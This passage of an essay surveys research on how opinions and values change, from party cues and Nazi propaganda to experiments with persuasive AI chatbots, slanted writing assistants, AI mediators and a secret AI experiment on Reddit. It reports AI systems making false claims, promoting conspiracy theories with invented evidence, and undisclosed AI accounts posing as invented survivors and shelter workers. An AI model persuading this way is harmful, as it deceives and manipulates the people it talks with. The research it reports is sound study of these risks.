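Voters often adopt a position because their side holds it, although democratic contest is supposed to expose them to competing reasons. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When students also learned their own party's position, they adopted it whatever the plan contained. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people.

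Students might not care much about welfare plans invented for a laboratory experiment. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with serving state legislators, who sent their constituents letters with randomly varied content. Voters often adopted their legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. They also did not think less of legislators who took positions the voters had previously opposed.

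But people also respond to a policy's content. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) found that when people had even a modest amount of information about a policy, it affected their opinions at least as much as their party's position did. Most voters rarely have that much information, so following a party may be a reasonable shortcut. It resembles the trust that Niker and colleagues found people placing in advisers who shared their outlook. Still, it is a kind of deference, and a public that accepts value change through democratic contest accepts a good deal of change that doesn't depend on reasons.

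The evidence that leaders changed public opinion on same-sex marriage is mixed. Rosenfeld gives some of the credit to Bill Clinton, who promised during his 1992 presidential campaign to support gay rights. Rosenfeld argues that leading Americans had been uniformly hostile until then, and that opinion began to grow more favorable that year in every generation. But the timing could be a coincidence, and Clinton later signed a law that blocked federal recognition of same-sex marriages. Lee and Mutz looked for a similar effect from Barack Obama's support and found that neither Democrats nor African Americans had shifted more than other people.

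Gallup found that 55% of Republicans supported legal same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022, but only 37% did by May 2026, while support among Democrats remained at 87%. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes during this period. This evidence is again only about timing, but it is a clearer hint that people were following their leaders, since one would then expect a drop like this 18-point one in one party and none in the other. Support among all Americans had fallen to 65%, so a snapshot from November 2022 would have recorded it at its peak.

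### Weak advertisements and strong propaganda

Political advertising appears to change adults' minds very little. During the 2016 presidential election, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which about 34,000 Americans watched either campaign ads or an unrelated commercial (*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, 2020). On average, an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second effect was too small to distinguish from zero. It made little difference whether the ad was an attack, who had paid for it or which party the viewer supported.

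An effect of 0.7 points could decide a close election. But a change that small in a candidate's popularity isn't a change in values, and even larger effects can apparently disappear within weeks, as with the attack ad Broockman and Kalla studied. These experiments didn't test how decades of commercial advertising might change the value people place on possessions or appearance. That would be much harder to test because hardly anyone has grown up without advertising, which leaves almost no comparison group.

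The history of same-sex marriage also suggests that well-funded messages have limits. Rosenfeld points out that its opponents were always richer and better organised than its supporters, and won nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. Public opinion moved against them anyway. Television may have contributed, since gay characters and celebrities became much more visible in the 1990s. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention this as a possible cause but don't test it. The six sources also leave out entertainment, unless it counts as propaganda, as some opponents of same-sex marriage believe.

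Propaganda aimed at children can be far more powerful. Between 1933 and 1945, young Germans met antisemitic ideas at school, in the Hitler Youth and in films, newspapers and radio. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to look for lasting effects. People who had grown up under the regime were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed antisemites, meaning that they gave extreme answers to a range of questions about Jews. Germans born earlier or later were much less antisemitic.

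This generation also lived through war and defeat as children, so comparing age groups can't prove that indoctrination caused the difference. But the effect was strongest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, which suggests that the propaganda worked by building on existing prejudice. The difference remained after more than fifty years of education and public debate against antisemitism. The contrast with campaign ads fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that many views are settled by early adulthood. Nazi schools taught pupils for years, with no competing message, while their views were still forming.

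### Values from condemned sources

If propaganda can leave traces for half a century, a snapshot of public values in 2022 will contain some of them. For example, a German woman born in 1932 might still have distrusted Jews in November 2022 because of what her teachers told her. Even if the public rejects propaganda as a way of forming values, a snapshot based on that norm would record her distrust as one of her values and protect it from any AI that tried to remove it by improper means.

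The objection also applies to democracies. According to Rosenfeld, most heterosexual Americans before the 1990s knew of no gay people among their acquaintances and heard only hostile opinions from their leaders. A snapshot from 1990 would have recorded the resulting attitudes as the public's values. An opponent of same-sex marriage could make the same complaint about 2022, arguing that favourable television and changes among the elite had produced the 71% support. Engineers could try to remove the tainted values, but they would need a history of each one that people on both sides accepted. Even after interviewing the same people three times, Lee and Mutz could explain only about 30% of a single change.

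People's rules for changing their minds have the same problem. Joe follows his church's teaching because he grew up in the church. People who are relaxed about advertising have seen it every day since childhood. If the sources are suspect, so are some of the snapshot's rules for judging them.

One reply is that a value's origin doesn't settle its worth. Hayek relied on this in his defence of acquired tastes. Someone may have learned to hate cruelty to animals from a manipulative film and still be right to hate it. On this view, the German woman's distrust is bad because it is unjust and baseless, and it would be just as bad if she had reached it on her own.

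But a value's origin can still be evidence of whether it is justified. Nazi teachers would have taught hatred of Jews whatever Jews were like, so their lessons gave pupils no reason to believe what they were told. A person who discovers that a conviction came from such a source, and can find no other support for it, ought to give it up. Most people will never check. If an AI or its developers check for them, they will be judging the public's values by standards from outside the snapshot, which the snapshot was meant to prevent. And if only the worth of a value matters, as the reply suggests, it is hard to see what is wrong with an AI that tricks people into adopting better ones.

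Another reply is that a rule for future change can be sound even if past changes broke it. Countries hold fair elections within borders that armies drew, and few people think this makes the elections pointless. In the same way, a snapshot could start from people's values as they were in 2022, however they were formed, and require only that later changes happen by acceptable means. People would not have to agree about history, and their values would not be frozen, since the German woman could still change her mind through argument or experience.

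Such a rule favours whoever shaped people's values first. The Nazi regime could use schools, youth groups and every radio station to spread its values. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to undo the damage has to rely on methods that barely change adults' minds, such as the conversations about immigrants that shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. Many of these values would disappear only when the people who held them died. That delay may be tolerable for a taste in soft drinks, but much less so for a hatred whose targets have to live with it in the meantime.

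The two replies are also in tension, because one treats the origins of values as unimportant and the other treats them as decisive from 2022 onwards. They are compatible only if the case for the rule doesn't depend on the claim that bad methods produce bad values. The case might instead be that manipulating people wrongs them whatever they end up believing, or that no single persuader should have so much control over what everyone values. Either idea would justify keeping values of doubtful origin in the snapshot while forbidding an AI to add more in the same way, though neither would show that the old values deserve to stay.

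## Experiments on how AI changes minds

Campaign ads and doorstep conversations usually change adults' views only slightly. In experiments, AI often has larger effects, at least at first. Most of these experiments measure opinions about policies, candidates or factual claims rather than values. Some test chatbots that argue openly, others test writing assistants that suggest slanted text, and others test systems that help groups find a statement their members can accept. The chatbots come closest to ordinary argument, but people can check very little of what they say.

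### Chatbots that argue openly

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its position on a 100-point scale.

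The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Kalla and Broockman had found almost the reverse with human canvassers, whose arguments had no detectable effect until they added personal stories. The difference may be because a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. But the canvassers were also trying to reduce hostility towards a group, which may respond to different strategies than policy opinions do.

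Personalising messages by giving the models information about the person, such as their age, party and reasons for their current view, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to individuals. Majorities in Germany, Britain and the United States objected to personalised political advertising before ChatGPT, but a ban on using personal data would apparently leave chatbots with most of their persuasive power.

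The two studies reached different results on whether conversation itself helps. Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which written messages also shifted attitudes on policies as divisive as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

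Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, affected persuasiveness more than personalisation did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, while a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

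Choosing replies this way comes close to what Klenk means by manipulation, because the choice doesn't depend on whether a reply gives anyone a good reason to change their mind. The chosen reply may still contain a good reason, but only because good reasons happen to persuade people.

#### Persuasion and accuracy

Across all the conversations, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The most persuasive versions tended to be the least accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

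The false claims seem to be a by-product of this persuasiveness, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. If so, developers could make a chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive, as long as it had enough true facts to use.

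#### Chatbots in election campaigns

Lin and colleagues tested similar chatbots during three national election campaigns in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional ads in earlier American elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, perhaps because those voters had less settled opinions of the candidates.

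Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots that discussed policies were more persuasive than those that discussed personalities. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

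These chatbots used the form of an argument, but their purpose was the same as a campaign ad's. The conversations were less like a democratic contest, because each participant heard only one side. In a real campaign, rival messages might correct some of the chatbots' errors and cancel some of their effect.

### Facts and conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI substantially weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. To find out why, they repeated the experiment with 2,193 American adults in *Just the Facts* (2026), removing possible causes of the effect one at a time. Each person described a theory they believed, and the AI argued against it. In the paper's first experiment, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. In the second, it fell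 from 80.5 to 65.9, while the confidence of people who had talked with the AI about something else changed by 1.4 points.

The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It then told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and confidence fell by just 3.8 points. The effect did not detectably change when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. But these comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so the warning, the debate framing and the length of replies may still matter somewhat.

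AI dialogue still influences people after disclosure, so its influence doesn't depend on secrecy. That influence mostly disappears when the AI stops giving reasons. These findings are the best evidence that AI dialogue persuades through argument.

In data from one of the 2024 experiments, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more, but those who scored well below average still changed theirs by about 12 points. The theories concerned facts, so the result may not apply to religious or moral convictions. If it does, an AI could use honest evidence to change the mind of someone like Joe, against his own rule for revising his views.

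The method also works when few facts are available, though somewhat less well. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

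### The same method for false conclusions

If people respond to the quality of the evidence, an AI should be able to argue them out of a false theory more easily than into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The AI argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. In the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects was small enough to be due to chance. About 91% of the theories were false.

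People also thought the AI that misled them had made stronger arguments and given them more new information. An AI spreading falsehoods on a government's behalf would fit the definition of propaganda, but the people talking to it might think they were having a well-informed conversation.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and those arguments raised belief by only 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which GPT-4o declined to promote the theory and sometimes argued against it.

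The remaining effect is the harder problem. An AI can mislead people with true facts by leaving out context or arranging the facts to suggest a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose. An AI that misleads this way automates what the campaigner did with ten true stories, and checking each claim wouldn't protect Miriam.

Developers' choices also made a large difference. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

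Truth had some advantages even without safeguards. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to cause very large changes of mind. They also made people much less willing to post in its favour on social media, while arguments for it did little to increase that willingness. After GPT-4o had misled people, a second conversation rebutting its false claims also left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew exactly who had heard which falsehoods and corrected them at once, which would rarely be possible outside an experiment.

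### More claims than anyone can check

Human debaters also select their evidence and make mistakes, so the experiments that best show what AI adds are those that compare it with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed British policies by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When 43 of the debaters used a training tool to practise against the AI, the gap narrowed but did not close.

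The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than the debaters who had practised against it.

Argument depends on listeners being able to examine the reasons they hear, and the unrestricted AI makes that difficult. Suppose Miriam asks a chatbot about assisted dying and receives 37 claims about foreign laws, palliative care and patient surveys in 15 minutes. She could look up only a few of them before the conversation moved on, and she would have no easy way to find out what the chatbot had left out.

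People are also unlikely to notice false claims. In these experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from one kind as from the other.

People discount some sources. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. But a source's apparent politics is a poor guide to its accuracy, and a chatbot that seems neutral could still be wrong.

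It is therefore partly right to call AI dialogue "simply argument." The AI persuades mainly by offering what look like reasons, and people who changed their minds in these experiments could usually point to something relevant. But they took most of what the AI said on trust, as a patient does with a doctor. Trusting an expert can be a good way to form a view, but only if the expert is reliable, and the same chatbot can be reliable or unreliable depending on its instructions.

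Slowing chatbots down would make their influence more like that of a human debater, but it wouldn't make their claims more accurate. An honest chatbot could leave people better informed than the campaigners it replaced. Some of the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

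An assistant that suggests the next few words of a sentence can influence people while they think they are expressing their own opinions, whereas the aim of a chatbot that argues for a position is fairly easy to see. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others with one set up to argue that it is bad. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

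Most participants didn't notice the slant, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Social media is a fairly mild topic, but Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on other issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Views on these questions depend more directly on moral values, although someone could still change their view of the death penalty because of a new belief about whether it deters crime.

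Telling people that the AI's suggestions were slanted, either before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift in their opinions, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, so the effect can't be due only to the information they contained. One explanation is that people who write down a view start to treat it as their own.

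*Reactive Writers (2026)* reports that people who write with AI come up with fewer ideas from memory and spend more of their effort judging and developing what the AI suggests. They can still reject any suggestion, but the assistant influences which considerations occur to them, and someone who approves each sentence may never notice which considerations are missing.

This resembles manipulation more than argument. It fits Susser and colleagues' definition well if a company chooses the slant and users can't easily detect it. It fits less well once users know about the slant, because the influence is no longer hidden, though it apparently still works. Disclosure may therefore make an influence open without giving people real protection from it. A model could also acquire a slant from its training data without anyone intending it, which would count as manipulation only on an account that doesn't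 require intention, such as Klenk's.

The known effects are short-term. In 2023 the researchers were still trying to find out how long they last. People who use an assistant every day might receive the same push repeatedly, or they might learn to ignore it.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also influence people without taking a side. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, helps groups find common ground. Members write their opinions, and one language model drafts statements the group might accept. A second model predicts how strongly members would endorse each draft. Members then criticise the result, and the system revises it.

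*Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred them, and that the statements took account of dissenting views instead of simply following the majority. The preference was modest, but an AI can serve many more groups than human mediators can.

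People can endorse a statement without changing their values. Joe and Miriam might both accept that "dying patients need better pain relief, whatever the law says about assisted dying" without changing their views on assisted dying at all. They would learn something useful about each other, and the statement could help a legislature decide what to do first.

The machine's goal is more controversial than its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that software designed to produce consensus may conflict with real deliberation, in which people are free to keep disagreeing. The machine also gives participants no new information, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), so it suits people who already know the issue. A group that shares a false belief could agree on a statement based on it.

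One reply to the objection about consensus is that a mediator could report where a group agrees and where it disagrees, then leave the disagreement to a vote, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests. This would support democratic contest, because people would still have a clear choice between rival positions. A mediator that only searched for wording nobody minded could hide that choice.

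Another kind of mediator works on the tone of a conversation. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither changed their position on the policy, but both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public. This willingness is arguably closer to a value than a policy opinion is, so the assistant may have changed something more basic than their positions.

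Even a neutral mediator has to choose words, though, and the experiments with writing assistants suggest that people don't always notice when suggested words favour one side. *Habermolt* points out a different limit. AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return to the discussion, so the paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. An agreement between two representatives would not show that the people they represented had changed their minds, or had heard the arguments that led to it.

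### What remains weeks or months later

Most effects of AI persuasion shrink considerably once the conversation is over. The table shows what researchers found when they contacted people again.

| Study | What people rated or did | Time since the conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral certain acts are | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
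| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | Presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The follow-up over 5 to 10 months covered 2,782 people. The AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the AI had at first raised far more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision months later.

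A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from conversations that typically took less than 15 minutes. Someone who talks with a chatbot every day could have hundreds of such conversations a year. The effects might add up, fade at the same rate, or cancel out if different chatbots argue for different things. No follow-up in the table tested repeated persuasion over a long period. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, unlike the users in an undisclosed experiment on Reddit. People outside such studies may not want to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long.

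The evidence on conspiracy beliefs is similarly mixed. Two months after conversations about the first attempt on Trump's life, participants were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. Participants in the conversations about Kirk scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later, but the conversations had no detectable effect on their beliefs about a more recent church shooting.

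### Evidence about values

Teng and colleagues come closest to measuring a lasting change in moral values. Two weeks after a chatbot argued for judging an act more strictly, people rated the act as more immoral, with the average rising from 3.2 to 4.7 on a nine-point scale. Two weeks after it argued for leniency, the average had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0.

The results should be read with caution, and not only because the sample is small. The stricter result comes from only 26 people, because some people's ratings were already too high for the chatbot to raise. The chatbot also pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the test would be clearer if the chatbot sometimes pushed people towards the extremes.

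They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that people rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally likeable and convincing, which isn't the same as asking whether they had noticed any influence. Views about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently than views about how wrong the acts were. Punishment may involve a separate judgement, or people's moral outlook may have changed less than their ratings of the acts suggest.

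Changes in political opinion are even harder to interpret, because many may reflect only new beliefs about the facts. Suppose a chatbot turns a man against a new hospital by falsely claiming that it would treat very few patients. If someone corrected the claim, he would probably support the hospital again. The participants whom GPT-4o had misled about conspiracy theories responded in roughly this way when they learned which of its claims were false.

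Corrections could therefore help separate changes in belief from changes in values. Researchers could let a chatbot argue about a moral question, correct every false or one-sided claim it made, and ask people months later how they weighed, for example, relief from suffering against protection for vulnerable patients. A difference that remained after the corrections would be much better evidence of value change than a shift in support for a policy. None of these experiments did this. They show that AI can change opinions, sometimes for months, but not how often it changes the values behind them.

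## AI persuasion in use and how the public reacted

In April 2025, members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView learned that undisclosed AI accounts had been arguing with them for months. Unlike most people in persuasion experiments, they had not agreed to be studied. The forum has almost four million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who replies directly to a post has to challenge some part of it, and a poster whose view shifts can award the reply a "delta". Few groups are so openly in favour of changing their minds through argument, yet many members were furious when they learned about the AI accounts.

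### The Change My View experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran the accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 34 accounts and more than 1,500 comments. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner. The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three versions of the system with ordinary users.

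| Who replied | What the replies drew on | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | The post alone | 16.8% |
| Personalised AI | The post and the poster's inferred characteristics | 18.0% |
| Community-aligned AI | Training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 2.7% |

For the personalised version, a separate model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The personalised replies did only about one point better than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personal data added very little.

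The AI's lead over human users is large but hard to interpret. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that had since disappeared. If people who weren't persuaded deleted their posts more often, the AI's success rate would look too high. The human figure also covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while the AI always posted the best of 16 drafts. A delta records only that someone publicly conceded a point, which might be a small factual correction with no lasting effect on their views.

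### Invented people

Some of the accounts claimed to be people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments written as invented people: a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. About 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience. A check of 100 of the identity classifications found no systematic errors, though the figures still depend on the model's classifications.

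Although Reddit users rarely give their real names, a false identity matters when it serves as evidence. Readers can judge the argument that higher pay for physics teachers would cause resentment in schools without knowing who wrote it. But if a shelter worker reports what she has seen, her experience is the evidence, and there is no such experience if she doesn't exist. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also persuaded people with personal stories, but nobody had made those stories up for the purpose.

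### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it ended. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused, according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025). On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about it and called it "psychological manipulation", Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported.

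In a note that the moderators published, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They said that members had come to the forum asking for arguments, that a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also argued that only a study of unsuspecting people could show how the public would respond to someone using the same technology maliciously.

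Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the University of Zurich's first reply to the moderators, in which the university said that the project had yielded important insights and that its risks were "minimal". The university had nevertheless formally warned the lead researcher. Its ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The committee later promised stricter reviews.

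Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then agreed not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

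### Which objections the record supports

The experiment combined several things that people might dislike, and critics often condemned them together. The evidence for each objection differs.

The lack of consent is the objection with the clearest support. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked beforehand. But requiring consent is mainly a rule about research. Nobody expects a canvasser or a columnist to get a signed form before making an argument, so the lack of consent explains much of the anger but doesn't show which influences on people's values are legitimate.

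**False identity.** The same moderator said that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. That objection would apply equally to a human who pretended to be a rape survivor to win a debate, so it is good evidence that people were applying an older norm to a new technology.

Jaidka and Ahmed list profiling without permission among the community's main complaints. It is harder to say how much the profiling mattered by itself. Any member could have read the same posts, although hardly anyone would read 100 of them before replying to a stranger. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, which 404 Media revealed after the first wave of anger.

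**The use of AI as such.** The forum had a rule against AI-generated comments, so some objection to AI itself existed before the experiment. But the members who objected had just learned that the experiment was secret, and they never had the chance to judge an AI that identified itself and argued honestly. Commenters on the Retraction Watch article disagreed about whether the use of AI mattered. One thought that only the words mattered, while another didn't want to change their worldview because of text that a language model had remixed.

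*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) reports a small YouTube trial in which researchers used an account that openly described itself as an AI agent to post comments challenging the claims in videos. Some commenters debated with it, some agreed, and one replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. This reaction was much milder than the one on Reddit, which suggests that secrecy and lies caused most of the outrage there. But the comparison is rough, because YouTube's comment sections aren't a close community with its own rules, and the trial was too small to be conclusive.

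The angriest members also may not represent the rest of the forum. The moderators' announcement drew around 1,500 comments, but nobody surveyed a random sample of members. Some posters found the AI's arguments convincing enough to award deltas, and it would be useful to know how many of them wanted to take the deltas back.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads for the November 2026 US midterm elections. The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political ads, as reported in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans.

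More than 70% of the 220 ads that the project had identified by 11 October didn't disclose their use of AI, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads*, which summarizes Fortune's reporting. Viewers could easily miss the labels that did appear. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released a video in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, made controversial statements. UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* notes that the AI label stayed on screen for three seconds.

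These ads differ from a chatbot that argues with a voter, because people chose the message and used AI to produce it. Much of the content was closer to a cartoon than a forgery. One ad showed Democratic politicians in bronze armour plotting inside a Trojan horse, which few viewers can have mistaken for real footage. Other ads invented evidence. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) describes an ad with a realistic scene of Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad carried an AI disclaimer, and the group behind it defended it as "grounded" in El-Sayed's public statements.

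Both ads would violate a norm against AI, but only the fake scene with El-Sayed would violate a norm against deception. Labelling the scene would not change that, because a label can disclose how an ad was made without indicating whether its message is true. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that viewers may recognise a video as artificial and still be influenced by its false claims.

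Candidates targeted by AI ads objected. Senator Jon Ossoff demanded the removal of an ad that showed him in a beauty salon, and Talarico began ending his own ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." A survey cited by NHPR found that 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats (66% to 58%), although their side had paid for most of the AI ads.

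Many of the candidates whom the ads supported lost, but their losses aren't evidence that voters punished them for using AI. In 2024 experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) told 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by one of the parties. Partisans recognised that their own party had violated a norm but liked it no less, and opponents and independents didn't lower their ratings of the party either. In another of the experiments, support for an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI rose from 29% to 38%. People seem to have blamed the technology more readily than the politicians who misused it.

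### Advertising in chatbots and state propaganda

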